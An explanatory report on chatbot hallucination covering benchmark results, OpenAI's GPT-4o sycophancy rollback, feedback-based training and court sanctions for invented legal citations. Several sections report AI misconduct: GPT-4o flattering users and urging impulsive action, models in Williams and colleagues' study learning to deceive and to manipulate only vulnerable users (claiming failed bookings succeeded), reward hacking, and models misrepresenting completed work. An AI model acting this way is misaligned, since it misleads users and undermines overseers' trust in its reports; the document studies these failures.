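On the research questions, search greatly reduced invented references. The share of claims with a failed reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Content failures remained much more common, at 29.5% for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

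The judge automatically fails the content of any claim whose reference fails, so the two kinds of failure overlap. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Share of claims on research questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
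| Reference fails | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Reference is real but doesn't support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Both hold | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

Search replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking's invented references with real ones, but barely changed how often the model cited a real source for something the source did not support (the middle row). Almost half of all claims still had this error. Claude halved this share.

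Claude may have scored better partly because it chose sources it could read. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited many more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model may then have seen only a title and an abstract, and can fill in the rest from its parameters. An encyclopaedia entry can still be a less useful citation for a scientist who wants the original evidence.

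### One citation, checked twice

Fan and colleagues illustrate this failure with a claim about SimpleQA, which the *HalluHard* project page places in a conversation about hallucination. The user asks what the word means, then asks for a straightforward benchmark. The assistant recommends SimpleQA, cites "Wei et al., 2024", and describes the benchmark as a set of challenging factual questions covering "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge".

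The judge first looks for the source. It finds a real paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, with matching authors and year, so the reference passes. It then compares the description with the paper's text. The questions are challenging and varied, as described, but they are not time-sensitive, because the paper requires reference answers that "should not change over time". The claim is mostly right, but it fails because the benchmark's strict rule rejects claims that are only partly supported.

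A reader who followed the citation would find a real paper on the right subject, and would have to read as far as its rules for writing questions to discover the error. In the third turn, the user finds SimpleQA too simple and asks about longer answers, so the mistake stays in the conversation uncorrected.

### Why mistakes carry over

In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more in later turns. Each time a chatbot answers, it receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so a reference it invented in the first turn becomes part of the text it continues. Ravfogel and colleagues found a simpler form of this effect in Llama-3-8B, which became less likely to complete a fact correctly after reading two false sentences.

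Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. Most models were between these rates.

Repetition is probably only part of the explanation, especially for Claude. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because a user who has heard the general answer tends to ask about details. The benchmark doesn't separate the effects of earlier mistakes and harder questions. An experiment could separate them by asking the same follow-up question after a corrected version of the conversation.

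In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns, which supports the idea that the questions affect the rate. Fan and colleagues noticed that coding conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention.

### Topics a model half knows

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions in five fields to test when models guess and when they abstain. In art and research, they used the same question templates for obscure but real items and for invented ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real artwork by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which is invented.

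The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure work has left a few. From these, the model can recognise the name and may have learned the artist's style or nationality, which gives it some chance of guessing right. As Kalai and colleagues argue, tests that count only correct answers reward such guesses. Invented titles may also sound invented, which would make them easier to reject for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge of the works.

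With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less often.

The coding results fit the same explanation. Without reasoning, GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its answers about Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, and in 62.0% of those about Elixir, a much less common one. Search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate for Elixir from 35.0% to 18.0%.

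Search should help most with obscure topics, since the model's parameters contain little about them, but these topics also have the least for search to find. Many web pages summarize a famous paper, while the only full account of an obscure one may be a PDF that the model can't open. If the model decides when to search, it may also treat a partly recalled answer as good enough and skip the search.

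### Chatbots in daily use

A claim faithfully copied from an outdated page would pass HalluHard, so the test can't show whether the answers people receive are correct. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, compares chatbots' answers with ones written by its own staff. Its first results, published in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, come from ten weeks of asking leading models the same questions every day. Staff assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

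The study scored answers on whether they were factually right, open about their sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on public issues. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. That is encouraging after TruthfulQA, although 22 questions can cover only a few misconceptions.

Most of the weaknesses involved when or where a statement is true. Some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, the same kind of mistake as the prescription one. The chatbots were also inconsistent about naming their sources, and one model stopped answering coherently.

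Search can correct errors like these or cause them. An outdated figure may come from the model's parameters, in which case a current page would fix it, or from an old page that the system fetched. A page may also accurately state a rule that applies only in England, which the model then uses to answer a question about somewhere else. The system can avoid such errors by checking each source's date and scope against the question, but a test of whether the source supports the claim doesn't reward this checking.

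### Does search replace training for truth?

Hicks and his co-authors claimed that connecting a chatbot to a database or a search engine does little to fix its indifference to truth. As practical advice, this now looks wrong for many uses. Search brought SimpleQA scores close to the maximum and halved Claude's average hallucination rate on a benchmark designed to be hard. GPT-5.2 Thinking's research answers fit their view better, since nearly half of the claims in those answers cited a real source that didn't support the claim.

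Fisher's test is whether a system has checked its statements before showing them, and it helps to explain the difference. A model that fetches a page can still write a sentence without comparing it with the page. HalluHard's judge makes that comparison after the answer is finished. A developer could add a similar check before the user sees the answer and remove claims that fail. This wouldn't require changing the model's parameters, though it would take time and money.

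The experiments don't show how well a purely predictive model would use search, because Claude and GPT-5.2 had both been through extensive post-training, which may have rewarded them for finding and citing good sources. TruthRL provides a more direct comparison, in which a truth-directed reward made Llama more accurate even when the prompt already contained web pages.

Somebody also has to decide which sources to treat as reliable. Almost any reference work will correctly name a country's capital, and a model given the right passage can answer by predicting the next word. For a disputed policy or a recent court ruling, the answer can depend on how the search engine ranks its results. The developer can leave the choice of sources to the search engine, write a list of trusted sites, or train the model to choose. Only the last option adds an objective aimed at truth to the model's training,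 but the first two also depend on someone's judgement of which sources are accurate.

Human ratings are a natural way to train a model to use sources, and WebGPT was an early attempt. Citations show raters where to look, but they can also make raters too trusting. In HalluHard, checking just over 120 claims took the two students around ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. Raters who only check that a link opens would reward a model for replacing invented references with real but irrelevant ones, which is close to what GPT-5.2 Thinking did when it had web search.

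An automatic judge could check claims against far more sources than people can. Using its verdicts as a reward would aim training at truth, in the sense that it would reward claims supported by a source. But it would also reward choosing pages the judge can easily read and making claims so vague that almost any page supports them. HalluHard's judge extracts only cited claims, so a model could also raise its score by omitting citations for claims that were likely to fail the check. To prevent this, a developer would have to penalise uncited claims as well.

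## ChatGPT's user feedback: the GPT-4o rollback and reports of factual errors

No company could pay people to check every answer its chatbot gives as carefully as the two students checked HalluHard's claims, but users do some of this checking themselves. A patient may notice that the chatbot's advice contradicts the leaflet that came with a medicine, or a programmer may find that its code won't run. Deployment feedback consists of the ratings, corrections, error reports and accepted suggestions from real use that a developer uses to evaluate or train a model.

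In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings. The model was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors.

### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users

ChatGPT users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, explains how these ratings entered GPT-4o's training. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals with different weights. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

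The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.30 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.12 to the flattering answer's reward. With one or two of the changes, the frank answer still leads. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. If the model starts with equal probabilities for both answers and β is 0.05 in the RLHF formula, the third change cuts the probability of the frank answer from 77% to 23%. (The real changes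 did not all act through the reward, so this is a simplification.)

Besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates a reply immediately hasn't yet acted on it, so the rating can't reflect whether the advice was good. Paid raters also tend to reward agreement, but users have an added reason to, because the opinion under discussion is often their own.

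OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison of the update with and without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed to the change.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automatic tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and runs an A/B test that compares the reactions of a small number of users with those of people using the old version. The April update generally did well in the automatic tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

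The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this particular fault because it relied on much the same kind of signal that OpenAI had used to train the model. OpenAI lists the test's measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. If a model has learned to get more approval by agreeing with people, a test that counts approval will record an improvement.

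OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first post-mortem "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

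### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even when A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress.

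OpenAI also changed the reward for its next major model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the model that replaced it. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

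These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a similar score. They still show that a developer can penalise flattery and keep a popular product. But a reply without flattery can still be false, so this reward isn't aimed at truth in the way that a reward for matching a reference answer is.

### What a signal can reveal about truth

User feedback is evidence of whether an answer is true only if users give it at different rates for correct and false answers. The likelihood ratio is the rate for false answers divided by the rate for correct ones, and a ratio of 1 means the feedback is no evidence either way. For a thumbs-down, the ratio should be above 1, since people object to errors they notice. For a thumbs-up, it should be below 1, but it can rise above 1 on subjects where the false answer is more pleasant.

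| Signal | What it mainly reflects | Information about truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | The user liked the reply | Weak, and misleading when a falsehood pleases more |
| Thumbs-down | An error, a refusal, the tone or bad news | Some, mixed with much else |
| Report of a factual error | The user believes a statement is false | More, if the user knows the subject |
| Written correction | The user says what is wrong | Contains a claim that someone can check |
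| Accepted code | The code looks useful | Some, since programmers often run it soon afterwards |
| Code that passes tests and stays in use | The code works | Strong, but only for what the tests and users exercise |

Developers sometimes mix signals from different rows. GPT-5 in ChatGPT included a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness, which is the only direct measure of truth among the three.

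A developer can use feedback to improve a system in several ways, the simplest of which is monitoring. Suppose the user in Edinburgh reports that the chatbot gave the English prescription charge. If such reports become more frequent after an update, the developer can investigate or reverse the update without deciding who is right in each case. A jump in complaints could also come from a change in the users or their questions, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't measure the error rate.

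The developer can also add the question and a checked answer to a test set for every later model. If the fault lies in the sources, for example because the search tool keeps returning the English page to users in Scotland, the developer can correct that without retraining, and the correction will help everyone who asks the same question. Reward training is the riskiest route because it changes the model's behaviour on questions nobody reported. If the reward model learns that users dislike replies about charges, it may give low scores to correct replies to patients in England.

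Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, OpenAI forecast how often it would make certain errors. It took real conversations with the model's predecessor, had the new model write the replies, and used another model to label them. It forecast 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer in which the model misrepresented what work it had completed. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel part of this error, but a forecast change of 10% is small compared with it. OpenAI also tested many categories at a lenient threshold of statistical significance without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance.

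### Ten errors among 28 flags

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Users flag 10 of the wrong answers and 18 correct ones that they didn't want to hear, such as one saying that a landlord was entitled to keep a deposit.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 882 | 972 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Users flagged 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. A flagged answer has a 36% chance of being wrong (10 out of 28), compared with 10% for an answer picked at random, so flagged answers are a good place to start looking for errors.

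The same flags would do damage if used as a reward. If the developer penalised all 28 flagged answers, 64% of the penalties would fall on correct ones. Collecting more flags wouldn't help, because users' mistakes aren't random. Users object to unwelcome truths in particular, so a model trained on a million flags would learn to avoid those truths more reliably.

The developer can fix this by checking each flagged answer against a source before using it. A perfect checker would confirm the 10 errors and clear the 18 correct answers. A checker that is right 90% of the time would, on average, confirm 9 errors and wrongly mark about 2 correct answers as errors, so about 83% of the confirmed flags would be genuine. An automatic claim checker can do much of the checking. The cleared answers are also useful because they show where users dislike the truth, and the developer can use them to test whether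 the next model still states it.

Checking the flagged answers doesn't find the 90 errors that nobody reported. To estimate how many there are, the developer has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. In a sample of 100, about 9 should be wrong, which implies about 90 errors among all 972. Adding the 10 confirmed errors gives about 100, the true total. A developer who counted only confirmed flags would put the error rate at 1% instead of 10%.

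Users miss errors because they are asking about things they don't know. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant includes an example in which a user shares some algebra that contains a mistake and asks whether it looks okay. Both GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, first respond that it is correct. The newer model then finds the mistake and solves the equation, while the older one wrongly concludes that there is no solution. A user who couldn't find the mistake alone might well thank either model.

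### Testing new models on reported errors

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), published when the model became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

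OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of test prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second consists of conversations, with identifying details removed, that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The third, the high-stakes set, consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI chose all three to show where models are most likely to hallucinate, and it warns that the results don't reflect how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use.

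The new model answers each prompt, and a language model with web access checks the answer for factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. This use of feedback is very different from the one that made GPT-4o worse, because OpenAI uses complaints to choose which conversations go into the test, not to judge whether the new answers are right.

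Other releases have produced similar reports:

| Model | Prompts | Compared with | Result reported by OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-main | Representative of ChatGPT use | GPT-4o | 26% lower share of claims with errors |
| gpt-5-thinking | Representative of ChatGPT use | o3 | 65% lower share of claims with errors |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
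| GPT-5.5 Instant | Flagged by users | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer factual errors |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by users | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer factual errors |

The GPT-5 results come closest to an error rate on ordinary traffic. For the first row, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. These figures count claims, and most responses contain several, so they don't support the article's inference that roughly one in ten responses could contain a hallucination. If a response made ten claims and each had an independent 9.6% chance of being wrong, the response would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower. By OpenAI's count, gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer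 responses with a major error than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer than o3.

Humans who assessed the same claims agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader only 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the humans had missed. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of about 10%. The comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the error rates themselves, provided the grader is equally strict with each model.

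Web search was available in these tests, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement. On questions that call for long answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without search. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA without search, where its error rate was 40%, compared with 46% for o3, and its accuracy was 55%, compared with 54%. A model can leave doubtful details out of a long answer, but a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. The larger gain on long answers may therefore come partly from leaving things out, as it did in the experiments with factuality rewards.

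### How the choice of conversations can flatter a new model

A test built from an old model's mistakes favours the new model. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong, but only 50 of those questions are missed by both. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 100 errors, the old model gets all of them wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong. The new model seems to make half as many errors, although it is no more accurate. Having the old model answer again makes the comparison fairer, because it will sometimes get a question right on the second attempt, but the questions it always gets wrong still count against it.

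This could have inflated the 37.3% figure. The size of the effect depends on what share of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.3 Instant rather than older models, and OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models". The high-stakes prompts would have the same problem if OpenAI had chosen them because GPT-5.3 had failed on them.

The 52.5% reduction is also relative, so it does not show how common false claims were in either model's replies. They could have fallen from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. It is unclear whether the announcement compares the number of false claims or their share. If it compares the number, a model could improve on this measure by writing less, and OpenAI describes the new model's replies as tighter. But on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the new model's replies were longer on average (1,922 characters compared with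 1,724), so shorter replies may not explain much of the gain in medicine.

For the two most recent models, OpenAI also measured whether the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall, so it may have made new errors in place of many of the flagged ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

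The second measure depends more on the user being right. If a user flagged a correct statement, a model that repeated it would seem to make an error, and would seem to improve if it dropped the statement. OpenAI doesn't mention checking whether the flags were correct. In the invented example, where 18 of 28 flags marked correct answers, the measure would mostly reward a model for giving in to mistaken users.

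Zieminski, in a newsletter about GPT-5.5's citations, reports the model's results on Artificial Analysis' independent test of knowledge, which measures something different from user reports. The model had the highest accuracy recorded until then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and seldom abstained. The test used GPT-5.5 itself, not the Instant version, without web search. Fewer errors in the conversations that users report can evidently coexist with a strong tendency to guess.

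### Finding the users who can be fooled

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the booking task, for instance, a model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A user who believes this is satisfied when rating the model and discovers the failure only later.

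In another version, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A model that manipulated all users would lose more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but a language model can avoid that loss by adapting to each conversation.

This makes the behaviour hard to find. A tester who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98²⁰), and the average satisfaction score will look excellent. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

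The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and the models were small by today's standards. The GPT-4o update later showed that feedback from real users could contribute to a related problem in a product used by 500 million people a week. However, OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, describes training a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "Love" reaction, and combining it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, Love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers also encountered reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure, and they had to balance the rewards carefully. Love reactions are a useful measure of whether people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but a very weak measure of whether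 its answers are factually correct.

### Learning from what users write back

Users also reply in words, and a correction such as "the bridge opened in 1931, not 1928" contains much more information than a thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper by Chuanyang Jin and colleagues, describes another Meta project that used such replies for training. When a user's next message showed dissatisfaction, a model used that message to rewrite its earlier answer. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. In a second method, a reward model scored answers using a profile of the user drawn from their earlier conversations.

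They used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following, and similar feedback also improved results on reasoning tests. Users decide what style or format they want, so their complaints about either are almost always valid corrections, and a request for a shorter letter doesn't need to be checked against a source.

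A complaint about a fact is different, because the user may be wrong. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model rewrites its answer to agree, the training pair trains it to prefer the error. This could easily happen, given how readily Claude 1.3 backed down in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The user's profile adds a further risk, because if the profile includes the user's opinions, a reward model can use them to predict which answer will please that person, whether or not it is true.

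One great advantage of a written correction over a rating is that it states a claim a developer can check. The developer can take the question and a candidate answer from the conversation, look up the date of the bridge in a source, and then decide whether to prefer the original answer or the rewritten one.

### Code that users keep or throw away

In programming, use itself can show whether an answer was right, because the user runs the program. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, from September 2025, it explained the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

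0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is the same calculation as for a test that deducts a third of a point for each error, with silence in the place of "I don't know".

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mainly stopped making suggestions that programmers would have rejected. TruthRL had much the same effect on Llama when Llama answered without documents, although TruthRL's reward came from reference answers and Cursor's came from users.

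A programmer may accept a suggestion in a moment and delete it a minute later. Even a longer look can miss errors, as Wen and colleagues' experiment with programming students showed. A developer gets better evidence by checking whether the code passes its tests and whether it is still in the program a week later or someone has reverted it (restored the earlier version). But a revert doesn't always mean the code was wrong, since a team may remove working code because it has dropped a feature. Code that stays in the program may also be wrong. For example, a security flaw can remain for years because nothing goes wrong until somebody exploits it.

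## Lawyers and invented citations: how users adapt

Lawyers can check a chatbot's citations by looking them up, just as programmers can test its code by running it. Courts in the United States, Britain and many other countries follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions to support their arguments, and databases hold the text of most of them. If users can learn to compensate for a model's false statements, lawyers should be among the first to do so. They have heard about the flaw, a check often takes only minutes, opponents have good reason to look for mistakes, and judges punish the mistakes they find.

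### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, records that they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, the two at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

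One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was a real case, and it had answered yes. The same model had produced the case, so its answer was not an independent check.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". He penalised the lawyers for failing to check the AI's output and then for misleading the court.

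Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order, which briefly spread the error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research databases, added the opinion's full text, with links to other invented cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who looked up the case could have found it.

Willison, the software developer who commented on the GPT-4o rollback, had expected the story to spread widely enough to keep lawyers from making similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a 2025 post about Charlotin's database, he called that assumption naive.

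### Rules, policies and who does the checking

The American Bar Association issued guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. *Oregon AI Sanction*, an account of the main court orders by the legal-data company Vaquill, explains that the opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to AI. Lawyers must carefully review any output they use in court, and how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. In *Park v. Kim*, also from 2024, a federal appeals court specified that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist.

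Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also have to make a certification about AI. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered and rejected such a rule. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required certifications for two years from one firm it had sanctioned. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

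Requiring people to check their citations can catch errors that merely requiring them to disclose the use of AI would not, provided they check the content of each case as well as its existence. Oregon Courts' notice to people who file documents counts a real citation as fabricated authority if it has little to do with the legal claim it is cited to support. HalluHard's judge applied much the same two tests, one for the reference and one for the content.

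Some firms had good policies that their lawyers didn't follow. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois firm of about 440 lawyers that required "meticulous" review of AI output. One of its partners, who had published on the dangers of unverified AI, put text from ChatGPT into a brief, including an invented case. She expected other partners to review her work, and they did, but the lead lawyer didn't regard reading the cases as part of his final review. The opposing lawyers later listed 14 places where cited cases didn't support the brief's claims. The firm and the partner had to pay about $60,000 between them.

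A ban on AI can fail too. The Oregon lawyer Bill Ghiorso had a policy against using AI for research or drafting. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred*, his staff found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, so they searched Google and copied citations from what looked like genuine legal analysis, without realising they were breaking the policy.

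In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief didn't exist. Repeated review does little to catch invented citations if no reviewer opens the cited decisions.

### The largest penalties

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real sources. Judge Mark Clarke ordered two lawyers to pay $110,204.38 in total. He fined the lead lawyer $15,500, at $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation, and the remaining $94,704.38 covered the opponents' legal fees. Clarke made a local lawyer who hadn't written the briefs pay 15% of those fees for exercising no oversight. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims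 permanently.

After the opponents exposed the invented cases, the lead lawyer deleted the citations but left the statements of law they had supposedly supported. Clarke called this an attempted coverup.

A Sixth Circuit order of March 2026 may exceed the penalty in *Couvrette*. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total at $116,315.09, made up of a $45,000 punitive payment for each of two lawyers and $26,315.09 in opponents' fees. However, Vaquill lists *Couvrette* as the largest US penalty in Charlotin's database. In Canada, the record was 31,150 Canadian dollars, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

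Most penalties are far smaller. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 US entries in the database that involved lawyers. Only 158 of them included a payment of more than a dollar, and the median was $3,000. Courts have also imposed other penalties. The client in the New York trademark case lost by default because of the lawyer's conduct. The Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months after they repeatedly failed to be candid about their errors.

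### What the rising count measures

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning. The counts below come from copies of the database and sources that quoted it at the time: Willison, MPR News (2025), American Legal Blogger (2026) and Vaquill.

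| Date | Cases worldwide | Added per day since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | 2.0 |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 | 4.0 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | 1,598 | 6.2 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.8 |

The June figure of 1,598 is a worldwide total. The US count was 1,058 at the start of June, according to the UNC Law Library, and 1,492 in October.

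The last column measures how fast Charlotin added cases, not how fast courts decided them. He told Bloomberg Government, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that keeping the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much", so the slower pace after June doesn't show that lawyers had become more careful. Counts by period also grew, with 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts Can Standardize a Response* (2026).

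A rising count doesn't show that AI-assisted filings contain false citations more often than before. The number of recorded cases is roughly

filings × share using AI × share of those with a false citation × share noticed × share recorded.

Suppose courts receive a million filings in each of two years, and the database records half of the problems anyone notices.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
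| Filings that use AI | 10% | 30% |
| Of those, filings with a false citation | 2% | 1% |
| Of those, filings where someone notices | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 450 |

The count more than quadruples although the error rate has halved. These numbers are hypothetical, but the real shares for use and detection have probably moved in the same direction. Opposing lawyers now know what to look for. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), for example, the plaintiff pointed out fabricated quotations in a federal government lawyer's brief, and the court confirmed that they were fabricated. Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations, which makes those decisions easier to find and count.

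Opposing lawyers are a less reliable safeguard against invented citations if they use the same tools. In June 2026, Amir reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge had removed lawyers on both sides of one case. Nobody knows how many false citations have gone unchallenged.

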